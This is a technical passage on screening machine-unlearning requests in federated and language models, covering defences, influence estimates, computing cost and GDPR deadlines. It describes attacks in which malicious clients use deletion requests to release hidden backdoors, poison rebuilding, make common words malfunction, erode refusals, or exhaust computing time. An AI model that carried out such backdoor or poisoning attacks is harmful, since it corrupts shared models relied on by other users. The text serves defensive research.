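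Suppose the ten clinics send updates of size 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1, 5.5 and 6.0, and the last two are malicious. Q1 is 2.3 and Q3 is 3.1, so the usual cutoff is 4.3. Both rules flag only the two malicious clinics. If those two leave, the usual rule flags nobody, while the upper-quartile rule flags the honest clinics at 2.9 and 3.1. The published attack success rates do not show which rule the researchers used.

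The usual rule can fail when there are more attackers. If the clinic with the update of size 3.1 were also malicious and sent one of size 5.8 instead, Q3 would rise to 5.5 and the cutoff to 10.3, so all three attackers would pass. Chen and colleagues tested their defence against only two malicious clients.

Even with λ = 0.1, the attack succeeded more than half the time on CIFAR-10. The two existing defences the researchers tried were less effective. One left the average attack success rate at 65%, and the other lowered it by only about 20%. Shrinking updates also takes little computation, but the results do not include the defence's false positive rate or its effect on accuracy. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows the rule and keeps each update below the cutoff.

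### Partial forgetting

If the server shrinks an honest clinic's update, the model only partly forgets the clinic's data. Suppose each round of unlearning normally removes half of the deleted photographs' remaining influence, so that about 3% is left after five rounds. If the server multiplies every update by 0.1, each round removes only 5% of what remains, and about 77% is left after five rounds. Multiplying by λ = 0.5 leaves about 24%. Real unlearning methods are less regular than this, but a smaller update will generally leave more of the old influence.

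The update may also contain what the local model learned from photographs the clinic is keeping, so shrinking it reduces their influence too. The clinic could object to a refusal, but if the server shrank the update without telling it, the clinic might believe the removal was complete. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* describes a protocol that might reveal the problem. The client tests the model on the hardest and most distinctive of the client's own examples.

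A harmful request also takes partial effect, and the attacker can submit more. *FedUP* (2025) warns that malicious clients might continually trigger unlearning to keep the model from settling. The server can still compare the shared model with a fixed earlier version, because it has both.

### Clients with unusual data

Chen and colleagues tested their defence only on clients with similar data. If one honest clinic treats mostly children and the other nine treat mostly adults, its updates may be much larger. Suppose the nine send updates with sizes between 2.0 and 3.1, and the quartiles across all ten clinics are 2.3 and 2.9. The cutoff is then 3.8, so the server shrinks an update of size 5.0 from the children's clinic.

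If many clinics specialise, attackers become harder to find. Suppose eight honest clinics send updates of size 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8, and two malicious ones again send 5.5 and 6.0. Q1 is 2.4 and Q3 is 4.8, so the cutoff rises to 8.4 and both attackers pass.

*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) measures how well a size check works when clients have very uneven data. In the system studied, clients send compact sums describing their data, and the server adds or subtracts these sums to recompute a simple classifier exactly. Quan and Montana set thresholds at the 99th percentile of 5,000 honest additions, comparing batches of equal size. On 10,000 other honest additions, the false positive rate was 1.38% for MNIST and 1.34% for CIFAR-10, close to the intended 1%. These averages can still hide repeated false alarms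 for a few unusual clients.

The same thresholds missed nearly all the malicious additions that an attacker had built from its own data, flagging none of 520 on MNIST and 13 of 520 on CIFAR-10. These additions were part of a privacy attack, which reconstructs what another client has deleted by observing how the classifier responds to known changes. The figures therefore do not measure how well a size check would catch harmful deletions, but they show that malicious messages can be ordinary in size.

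Artificial messages that ignored the limits of real data were easy to catch, because their size was up to about 300,000 times the threshold. But when, on MNIST, Quan and Montana shrank each message to the threshold, the classifier still changed by 149 times the limit for honest updates, so limiting a message's size does not always limit its effect on the model.

In this system, the server could measure that effect directly with a trial removal, without access to the individual records. It would subtract the submitted sums from a copy of its totals, recompute the classifier and test it before release. Quan and Montana did not test this as a screening method.

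However, checking accuracy would not always separate harmful requests from honest ones. In *BadFU*, five clients trained a shared CIFAR-10 model, each with images mostly from a few classes. A request that released a backdoor lowered accuracy from 84.84% to 83.90% and raised the attack success rate from 21.55% to 99.32%. An honest client's request lowered accuracy more, to 81.29%. Any fixed limit on lost accuracy that stopped the harmful request would have stopped the honest one too, although the two requests may have covered different amounts of data.

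### Protecting the unlearning process

Malicious clients can also interfere after the server has selected what to remove. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers a server that has found some malicious clients and is rebuilding the model without them. Other malicious clients remain because they behaved normally during training. In the BadUnlearn attack, these clients send harmful updates during the rebuilding to keep the new model close to the poisoned one.

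Their defence, UnlearnGuard, uses the models and client updates that the server stored during training. For each remaining client, it estimates the update that the client would send now:

estimated update = stored update + H × (current model − stored model).

Here H describes how the client's update changes as the model's weights change, and the server approximates H from earlier rounds. One version of UnlearnGuard compares the estimated update with the client's recent stored updates. If the estimate is further from any stored update than those updates are from one another, the server asks the client for an exact update.

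A second version compares directions as well as sizes, because an attacker could evade a distance test with small updates that point the wrong way. It also rescales an accepted estimate to the median size of the client's recent updates. As printed, the direction test sets an *upper* limit on similarity, which may be a misprint, because it would accept an estimate that pointed the wrong way.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the rebuilt model can be from one retrained from scratch. If both start from the same weights, the distance between them after t rounds is at most

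ηM × (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ), where ρ = √(1 − ημ).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, M is the largest possible estimation error, and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When ημ is small, the limit approaches about 2M/μ after many rounds. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, which is generally not true of neural networks. It also assumes that the server found every malicious client during training, so it does not cover the undetected attackers that BadUnlearn relies on.

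The method was tested against those attackers in experiments on MNIST, with 100 clients during training. The server removed 20 malicious clients before rebuilding the model, and a fifth of the remaining 80 then attacked the rebuilding. The figures below are error rates on test images when the attackers had also disrupted the original training. FedRecover is an earlier method that also estimates client updates from stored history.

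| How the server combined updates | Retraining from scratch | FedRecover | UnlearnGuard, distance | UnlearnGuard, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 7% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

The retraining figures come from runs in which nobody attacked the rebuilding. The direction version also kept error between 5% and 8% when the attackers knew how the defence worked. The stored history took as much as 200 GB, even for this small image task.

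UnlearnGuard does not check whether the data should be removed. When a client asks to delete masking samples, more faithful unlearning can make the backdoor stronger. In *BadFU*, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.32% after full retraining and 90.76% after FedEraser, which is less exact. A server would therefore need to screen the request separately. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes robustFU, a method designed to resist adversarial requests by generating conflicting examples and reweighting each update.

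### Testing behaviour instead of size

*BadFU* also tested defences that combine updates robustly during training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after the harmful request was still 96.33% with the median and 76.97% with the trimmed mean. The trigger scanner Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged one class in a clean federated model and missed an active backdoor in another model. *BadFU* suggests comparing the data in a removal request with ordinary training data, but the server would need the clients' help to do this without seeing the records.

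Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, instead test how each client's model behaves. Their method, SURA, repeatedly pushes the model to do worse on ten clean images that the server owns and looks for signs of a backdoor in how the model responds. Across six backdoor attacks, SURA outperformed other methods that used the same amount of clean data. SURA is designed to find malicious clients during training, but a server could try the same test on the shared model before and after a removal. However, masking samples might hide the backdoor until the removal takes effect, and an honest removal might also change the model's response.

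## Screening requests to language models

The operator of a language model can usually read a removal request, but the request often names a person or a topic rather than specific records. Suppose a retired judge asks a chatbot company to remove what its model has learned about her. Facts about her may appear on thousands of web pages, and the company may not know which of them it trained on, so unlike the skin-mark company, it cannot match her request to stored records.

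Most unlearning methods still need text to work on, and *From Anchors to Supervision* notes that they usually assume the requester will supply it. The judge might send articles about herself or a list of questions and answers. The company would then train its model to do worse on that text, which may never have been in its training data.

Damage is also harder to measure in a language model. The skin-mark model has one task, so its operator can count correct answers. A chatbot explains history, solves equations and declines dangerous requests, and a removal can damage one of these abilities while leaving the others intact.

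### What a trial removal has to measure

General ability is the easiest to measure because standard tests exist. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems.

Refusals need a separate test. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and unlearning requests can weaken these refusals, according to research by Song and colleagues cited in *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). The operator can give the original model and the copy the same 500 harmful requests. If the copy answers 20 that the original refused and refuses 5 that the original answered, the net loss is 15 refusals. The standard error is √(20 + 5) = 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The operator should also count refusals of harmless questions, because some unlearning methods teach the model to refuse questions about the removed topic, and these refusals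 may spread to other topics.

The operator also has to test knowledge of related topics and the model's response to words that happen to occur in the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built tests for both. In one experiment, they made a small Llama model unlearn the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle in 1986. They then asked questions that the removal should not have affected:

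- general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination
- the closest topic, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight
- questions of the same form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres
- questions with a shared word, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original model and, below it, six unlearning methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on retained examples, and NPO (negative preference optimization) is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent.

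| Model | General knowledge | Closest topic | Same form | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 85 | 16 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 87 | 12 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 84 | 0 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 88 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 0 | 36 | 70 |

Five of the six methods kept the general-knowledge score within 2 points of the original, so a check that used only that score would probably have passed them. All six lowered the score on the closest topic by at least 28 points.

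In this experiment, the only training examples about the shuttle were about the disaster. When Peleg and colleagues added other examples about the shuttle, the losses were smaller but did not disappear. In a later test, they removed four topics in turn from a Ministral model. With PDU, the MMLU score rose from 65.3% to 67.0%, while accuracy on the closest topics fell from 38.7% to 18.7%.

A small change in performance can also mean that the removal failed. After RMU, the model gave only 4% of the Challenger facts when asked for them directly. When given the facts and asked for the event, it still answered correctly for all of them. An operator should therefore confirm that the target has been removed from the copy before relying on a low damage score.

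The operator also has to decide how much forgetting is enough. *SAUL* (2026) describes a method that stops unlearning once the model meets a chosen criterion, and warns that too strict a criterion can remove related knowledge or harmless abilities. The same request could pass a trial removal under one criterion and fail under a stricter one, so the operator should fix the criterion in advance and use it for the comparison removals too.

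### Ordinary words in the forget set

An article about the judge contains her name and the dates of her cases, but most of its words are ordinary. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) distinguishes words that identify the target from "structural" ones, such as function words and punctuation, which the model also needs for other text. Unlearning the structural words can damage the model's general language ability.

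This can happen without malice. After RMU, the model in the Challenger experiment malfunctioned whenever a prompt contained the word "Challenger" with a capital letter, even when the question was about the letters in the word. It did not malfunction when the word was in lower case.

A requester who writes the forget set can make the problem worse on purpose. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a manipulated text can link common, harmless words with the content to be forgotten. When other users' prompts contain those words, the model invents answers or responds as if it knew nothing.

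Ren and colleagues' remedy, Scope-aware Unlearning, adds a term to the training objective to help confine the forgetting to its target. It needs no extra data processing and works with existing fine-tuning methods. They report that it made models significantly more robust to the attack. The method limits the harm a request can do but does not screen requests.

An operator could also find ordinary words that are unusually frequent in the submitted text, write everyday questions containing them, and test the unlearned copy of the model on those questions with and without the words replaced. If the copy fails only when the words are present, the wording of the forget set has probably caused the damage. The operator could then rewrite the text and still fulfil the request.

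### Forget sets written by the operator

Under the April 2026 proposal in *From Anchors to Supervision*, mentioned earlier, the judge would give only her name, and perhaps a short description to distinguish her from others with the same name. The method, called MAGE, then builds the forget set by questioning the model:

1. Ask the model ten times for facts about the judge, and list the people, places, dates and works it mentions.
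2. Score each item by the share of answers that mention it, and drop items with low scores.
3. Ask how each remaining item relates to the judge, and repeat the process to build a network of linked items.
4. Follow paths through the network, favouring strong links, and have the model write questions and answers about the judge.
5. Write a second set about her neighbours in the network, which the model should continue to answer correctly.

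If four of the ten answers mention Leeds, Leeds scores 0.4. An item that appears in only one answer scores 0.1. MAGE discards it as probable noise because its score is below 0.2, the cutoff the researchers used for famous people.

The judge can no longer fill the text with common words or include another person's private information, but she still chooses whom to name. Someone who planted false stories in the training data might also influence what the model recalls. The researchers did not test any malicious requests, so the security benefit is unproven.

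The operator gets a somewhat less accurate picture of what the request covers. In one example, MAGE's forget set covered six of the eight entries in a fictitious author's full profile but missed the author's gender and parents' occupations. It also contained a wrong birth year beside the correct one, and book titles that were not in the profile.

When the researchers varied the share of correct statements in the forget set from 0% to 100%, the unlearning results barely changed. The method therefore works about as well with invented facts, but this may also mean that the unlearning affects the whole subject, not just the facts listed.

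The main results for famous people are consistent with that concern. The table shows Llama-2-7b-chat's average results for eight people. The first two columns measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced, and TriviaQA tests general trivia. ELUDe builds its forget sets from Wikipedia with help from another language model.

| Model | Facts about the person | Related topics | MMLU | TriviaQA |
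|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.69 | 42.4% | 0.41 |
| MAGE, gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| MAGE, NPO | 0.33 | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.17 |
| ELUDe, NPO | 0.37 | 0.45 | 39.8% | 0.15 |

MAGE did about as well as the method that used outside sources. With NPO, it halved the score for facts about the person, but it also cut the score for related topics by 41% and the TriviaQA score by 59%. MMLU fell by only about a point. Part of the TriviaQA loss may come from a change in answer style, because that score compares wording, but the loss is still hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that MAGE preserves overall utility.

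If the operator uses NPO, a fixed limit on damage to related topics could therefore reject almost any request about a famous person. It would be fairer to compare the damage with that from trial removals of other, equally well-known people.

### Damage to people and topics nobody named

An unlearning request can be harmful even if it contains only a name. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, language models represent different people, places and concepts with overlapping patterns of internal activity, so removing one can damage the model's knowledge of another. A requester can cause this damage maliciously, by choosing names that will produce it, or by accident.

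A reviewer would have trouble predicting the damage from the names. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in spelling between linked names averaged only 0.07. Their similarity in meaning was moderate, at 0.66.

The researchers tested two models on general facts, medical terms and social groups, using two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The figures below are each model's averages over the six combinations of topic and method. The last column shows the effect of the paper's defence, which repairs the model after the removal.

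| Model and what the questions covered | Original | After removal | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: sensitive topics, not requested | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama: requested topics | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Llama: unrelated topics | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen: sensitive topics, not requested | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen: requested topics | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen: unrelated topics | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

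Performance fell as much on the sensitive topics as on the topics in the request. The wrong answers were often fluent. One described Australia as a science-fiction film. In another example, the original model refused to misrepresent Nintendo as a medical technology company, the damaged model agreed to do so, and the repaired model again gave a correct answer. This single example does not show how often refusals change.

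The researchers also compared the harmful requests with random ones of the same size. Harmful requests lowered scores on the sensitive topics by an average of 0.33, and random requests by 0.05. On unrelated topics, the figures were 0.08 and 0.03. A trial removal would therefore give a much clearer warning if the operator tested the model on the sensitive topics. However, the random requests matched the harmful ones in size but not in how thoroughly the model forgot the material they named.

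Gentler removal does not avoid the problem, because the losses on sensitive and requested topics rise together. As the researchers increased gradient ascent from one pass to eight, the loss on sensitive topics rose from 0.07 to 0.86 and the loss on requested topics from 0.03 to 0.80.

The defence, SAUP, starts with a list of topics that the operator wants to protect. Before the requested topics are removed, it compares the model's internal representation of each protected topic with its representations of the requested ones. It measures similarity by the angle between two representations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. A protected topic counts as at risk if the similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer of the model.

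After the removal, SAUP trains the model on correct answers about the topics at risk, while continuing to suppress the requested ones and pushing the two sets of patterns apart. It also has to avoid restoring what the requester wanted removed. Let v be the change in the model's weights that would restore a protected topic, and u the change that would restore a requested one. If they point partly in the same direction, SAUP replaces v with

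v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u,

which removes the part of v that lies along u. For example, if v = (3, 1) and u = (2, 0), then v·u = 6 and ‖u‖² = 4, so the new change is (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1).

The separation was imperfect. On Llama, the repair restored about 85% of the lost knowledge of sensitive topics, but also about 39% of the lost knowledge of the requested topics. A requester might reasonably say that the operator had undone part of the removal. Qwen regained less, but it had also forgotten less.

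The paper also tested a simpler check based only on the model's answers. This check flagged a protected topic if the topic's score fell by at least 0.3 and ended at 0.5 or lower. Of the 522 topics that SAUP classified as at risk on Llama after NPO, the simpler check did not flag 167 when it used one question per topic, or 68 when it used three.

These were not necessarily misses, because an overlap in the model shows only a risk of damage. An operator also doesn't need to find every damaged topic to decide whether to hold a request, and a check that flags most of them would probably catch a request that harms several. But the results include no false positive rate for honest requests.

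SAUP's own detection had an advantage in these experiments because the researchers used the same measure of overlap to choose the harmful requests and to find the topics at risk, and every target was on the operator's list. An attacker who chose names differently, or whose target was missing from the list, might go undetected.

In the paper's scenario, the operator is not allowed to refuse a legitimate request, so both checks lead to repair instead of rejection. For language models too, limited searches found no study that reports error rates for accepting or rejecting requests after a trial removal.

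### Long streams of requests

Each of these experiments involved only a few removals, but the developer of a popular chatbot could receive requests every week. Xu and colleagues tested longer sequences. They trained each model on 600 invented texts containing personal information, imitation copyrighted work or harmful content, then removed up to 300 of them one at a time.

They give three reasons why damage builds up. Overlapping requests repeatedly suppress the same common words, successive updates can be unstable, and the weights drift further from their original values. Their method, FIT, has a countermeasure for each:

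- It skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the model's loss on the new request. This second test helps to keep two sentences that differ only in a person's name from counting as duplicates.
- It estimates how strongly the loss depends on each request. It uses aggressive unlearning methods when the dependence is weak and gentler ones when it is strong.
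- It finds the layers most relevant to the request and updates only the top quarter of them, or 8 layers in a model with 32.

To measure damage, the researchers compared each model with a reference model that had learned only the retained texts:

retain utility = max(0, 1 − |R / R_ref − 1|).

R combines three measures of how well the unlearned model performs on the retained texts, and R_ref is the same score for the reference model. If R is 0.30 and R_ref is 0.40, retain utility is 0.75. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. NPO+KL is NPO with an added penalty for changing the model's answers on retained text. O³ is an earlier method designed for streams of requests.

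| Method | Retain utility, 60 requests | Retain utility, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests | GSM8K, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| NPO+KL | 0.68 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| O³ | 0.90 | 0.63 | not tested | not tested |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |
| FIT without switching methods | 0.82 | 0.07 | 62.4% | 14.1% |

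Gradient ascent had ruined the model by the 60th request, and its final MMLU score was about what random guessing would give. FIT kept general ability almost intact, but its retain utility fell to 0.71. Forgetting also became less accurate, with a matching score for the removed texts falling from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300.

The last row shows that a single test can miss large losses in performance. Without the ability to switch methods, FIT lost nearly all its retain utility and most of its mathematical ability, but its MMLU score was less than 4 points below the reference.

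Checking requests one at a time would also have trouble here, because with FIT, retain utility fell by an average of only about 0.001 per request, far too little to notice in a single trial removal. The operator would need the cumulative check described earlier, with an equally long stream of ordinary requests as the baseline.

FIT's estimate of how strongly a request affects the model could help an operator decide which requests to test more thoroughly. FIT uses the estimate only to choose an unlearning method. It applies the gentlest methods to requests involving the data the model depends on most, and these methods may leave more of the data's influence behind.

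Xu and colleagues recognise that an attacker might send many requests to make a model collapse, but they used predetermined streams of requests and did not simulate such an attacker. Real requests may also arrive in bursts and cover a wider range of subjects than those streams did. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists repeated requests among the field's open problems.

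## Computing cost and delay

An operator that receives requests every week spends time on each check as well as each removal. Suppose retraining the skin-mark model takes two hours on one graphics processor (GPU), testing a version on the 5,000 held-out photographs takes a minute, and a reviewer spends half an hour on each flagged request. If the operator uses 99 random removals for comparison and flags 5% of requests, the first check takes the following time.

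| Part of the check | Time |
|---|---|
| Retraining a copy without the requested records | 2 hours |
| Testing the original and the copy | 2 minutes |
| Retraining and testing for 99 random removals | about 200 hours |
| Human review, averaged over all requests | 1.5 minutes |

The random removals account for about 99% of the total. The operator can reuse them for later requests of similar size, as long as the model has changed little. Spread over 50 requests, they take four hours per request. But a request from one small group, such as the apple images described earlier, may need its own baseline, which the operator may never use again.

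*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) cites an unlearning method for simple models that is about 1,000 times faster than retraining. That speed-up would cut two hours to seven seconds, so testing would take longer than unlearning. All 99 random removals would take less than two hours.

### When a trial is wasted

If a request passes, the trial adds almost no computation, because the operator had to unlearn the records anyway and can release the copy it has just tested. If the operator refuses the request, the two hours of retraining are wasted. If it sends the request to a reviewer, it can keep the copy and release it later, as long as the live model has not changed.

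Running trials in parallel also wastes work. Suppose three clinics make requests on the same day and the operator tests each on a separate copy of the current model. Even if all three pass, the operator cannot release any of the copies, because each leaves out only one clinic's photographs. It has to retrain a fourth time, leaving out all three sets. Testing the requests one after another, each on top of the last accepted copy, avoids this waste but creates a queue. At two hours each, 100 requests would take more than eight days.

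### Estimating the effect without unlearning

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a record without changing the model. Removing record z changes the held-out loss by about

(1/n) ∇L_val^T H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- n is the number of training records.
- L(z) is the model's loss on record z, and L_val is its average loss on the held-out set.
- ∇ marks the gradient of a loss, written as one slope for each weight.
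- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- T turns the first gradient on its side, so that the whole product is a single number.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula in two steps. Removing z shifts the weights by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z), and the held-out gradient converts that shift into a change in loss. A positive result means the model gets worse.

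In a small example, a model has a single weight, θ, which is also its guess for every record. Its loss on a record with value x is ½(θ − x)². The values of the 100 training records average 3, so training sets θ to 3. Twenty of the records have the value 6. The held-out set is one record with the value 4. H is 1, the held-out gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, and the gradient for a record with value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing one such record will raise the held-out loss by (1/100) × (−1) × 1 × (−3) = 0.03. Retraining without the record raises it by 0.031.

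For a group of records, the usual method adds up the individual estimates. For all 20 records with the value 6, that gives 0.6. Retraining without them moves θ to 2.25 and raises the loss by 1.03, so the estimate misses over 40% of the harm. Heo and colleagues add a term for how the records act together:

(1/2n²) u^T H_val u,

where u is the sum of H⁻¹ ∇L(z) over the group and H_val is the Hessian of the held-out loss. In the example, u is −60 and the extra term is 0.18, which brings the estimate to 0.78.

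### Accuracy on neural networks

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that developers rarely train them to convergence. The researchers trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the text that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out that text. The high-scoring records were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

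A more direct test is to remove records and retrain. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages. They removed 50 passages one at a time and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects averaged 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. An operator could use such scores to decide which requests to examine first, but hardly to set a precise threshold.

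Removing large groups of training examples gave a clearer signal. For ten test passages, the researchers removed the 1% of a much larger training set that their method rated most helpful. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.9. Removing the 1% rated least helpful lowered perplexity by 0.7.

The accuracy of these estimates seems to depend heavily on how similar the records are. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested random groups on three small models. Their corrected estimates had median R² values between 0.945 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match, but they made the comparison with a calculation that penalises large departures from the original model, not with actual retraining. Heo and colleagues did retrain, and deliberately chose groups of similar records. The ordinary sum correlated strongly with the retraining results on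 handwritten digits but hardly at all on harder tasks, and their extra term raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The ordinary sum is therefore least reliable when similar people leave together, which is also when an honest request is most likely to look harmful.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found that the ranking of records by their effect on loss differed from the ranking by their effect on the margin between the right answer and its closest rival, even when they calculated both effects exactly. An operator that cares about accuracy but estimates loss may therefore examine the wrong requests first.

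Influence estimates also take computation to set up. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, one version of the method in *LoRIF* needed about 186 hours to build an index of gradients. It could then score every example against 1,000 queries in under four minutes. But the index describes only one version of the model, so an operator that released a new version every week would have to rebuild it each time. On the same hardware, each rebuild would take almost eight days, which is longer than the time between releases.

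### Testing requests in batches

Suppose exactly one of 64 requests is harmful. The operator unlearns all 64 together on one copy, and the copy fails. It then tests 32 of them. If that half fails, it contains the harmful request; otherwise the other half does. Repeating this with groups of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 finds the request after seven trials instead of 64. The operator needs at most one more run to remove the other 63 together. If none of the 64 is harmful, the first trial clears them all.

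Splitting a failed batch in half to find the harmful request works only if that request causes a similar drop in any batch. Suppose five people supplied all the records for one small group, and three of them are in one half of the batch and two in the other. Removing the whole batch deletes all the group's records and lowers accuracy by a point, but each half passes on its own because the model still has the records from the other half. The operator knows that the batch is harmful but can't trace the harm to any single request.

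Effects can also cancel out. If one clinic withdraws mislabelled photographs and raises accuracy by 0.8 points, that gain can hide most of a 1-point loss caused by another request. Choi and colleagues warn that an estimated group effect near zero may consist of large opposing effects. In one group of handwritten digits, they found two clusters of records whose estimated effects had opposite signs for several digits. Measuring each class separately would reveal some of these cases, but not those in which both effects fall on the same class.

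Even without cancellation, a harmful request is harder to detect in a larger batch. Suppose the effects of honest requests on accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and random variation in training has a standard deviation of 0.25 points. At a false positive rate of 1%, the check detects a request that lowers accuracy by 1 point about 92% of the time if the request is tested alone. In a batch of 64, the combined effect of the honest requests has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and the detection rate falls to about 13%.

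If the check would flag 5% of honest requests when testing them individually, a batch of 64 honest requests has a 96% chance of containing at least one of these, so the operator would often have to keep splitting batches that contain no attack. Filling a batch also takes time. An organisation that receives ten requests a year would wait more than six years for 64.

### An attack on computing time

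Marchant and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can make unlearning slow without making the model inaccurate. They studied certified removal, which meets the formal standard for approximate unlearning described earlier. Each fast update adds to β, an upper limit on the accumulated error. The operator must retrain from scratch once β exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ))),

where σ is the amount of random noise added during training, and ε and δ are the two numbers in that standard. The attacker contributes slightly altered training records whose removal increases β unusually fast, then asks for their deletion one at a time.

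The table shows how many requests the operator could process with fast updates before it had to retrain. Binary-MNIST contains only handwritten threes and eights.

| Dataset | Accuracy without and with the attack | Requests before retraining, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.7% → 86.7% | 71.6 → 18.5 |
| Binary-MNIST | 95.4% → 95.4% | 132 → 8.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.6% → 75.6% | 119 → 38.9 |
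| Human activity sensors | 83.8% → 83.6% | 42.2 → 8.95 |

At the Binary-MNIST rates, 500 requests would trigger about 4 retrainings without the attack and 55 with it. Under some settings, the first malicious request triggered retraining. The attacker did not need the operator's training data, because similar data worked almost as well.

The experiments used simple linear models. Methods with a fixed running time avoid this particular attack. Stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small, also helps by making the model less sensitive to individual records. With regularisation ten times stronger, the Binary-MNIST operator could process 512 requests between retrainings even under attack, but accuracy without an attack fell from 95.4% to 92.6%. Marchant and colleagues also considered filtering out highly influential records, but some legitimate records have a large influence too.

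A screening system can be attacked in a similar way. Sending a request takes the attacker very little effort, while the operator has to run a trial and perhaps build a new baseline. An attacker could send many requests with effects close to the threshold, so that each one also needs a reviewer. Even if none of them damages the model, the resulting queue delays requests from honest users and may lead the operator to approve removals without checking them.

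### Rate limits and tiered checks

A rate limit caps the number of trials that one account can trigger. The operator could, for example, combine everything an account submits in a week into a single trial, so that 500 one-record requests take no more computing than one. The limit doesn't stop an attacker with many accounts, and Marchant and colleagues note that attackers could create fake accounts. A cap on the total number of trials would stop the overload, but it would also delay honest people when many leave at the same time, as 23andMe's customers did.

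A tiered check runs the fastest tests first. The operator might match records, then apply BAU's uncertainty score or an influence estimate, and reserve trial removals for requests that look unusual. Suppose an influence estimate takes one minute and clears 90% of 1,000 requests. The estimates take about 17 hours, one combined retraining for the 900 cleared requests takes two hours, and separate trials for the other 100 take 200 hours. The total is about 219 hours, excluding the random removals, instead of 2,000 hours for separate trials of every request. Most of the saving comes from removing the cleared requests together, since the operator has to unlearn them anyway.

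Using the influence estimate to decide which requests get a full trial saves computation but misses more attacks. If the estimate catches 80% of harmful requests and the trial catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches only 72%. An attacker who knows about the estimate can also design a request to pass it, and requests to remove masking samples may pass without being designed to. Sending a random sample of cleared requests to a full trial would give the operator some idea of what the estimate misses.

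*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses a similar sequence to find poisoned records in the training data of summarisation models. An influence estimate selects a small set of records, and further tests look for problems such as toxic language or factual errors. For models with 400 million parameters, the influence step took less than an hour on one GPU. The whole process, including unlearning, took a quarter to a sixth as much computation as full retraining. Between 85% and 92% of the flagged records were poisoned. The defence restored 85% of normal behaviour, or 78% to 82% when attackers adapted, for example by keeping each record's influence moderate. In these tests, 2.5% to 50% of the data was poisoned, so flags would be correct less often where harmful records are rarer.

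### Legal deadlines

Article 12(3) of the GDPR, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, gives an operator one month from receiving a request to tell the person what action it has taken. The operator can extend this by two months where necessary, given the complexity and number of requests. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?* adds that the operator must announce and explain the extension within the first month. Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (2026) restated these limits in a decision that the European Data Protection Board published in March 2026.

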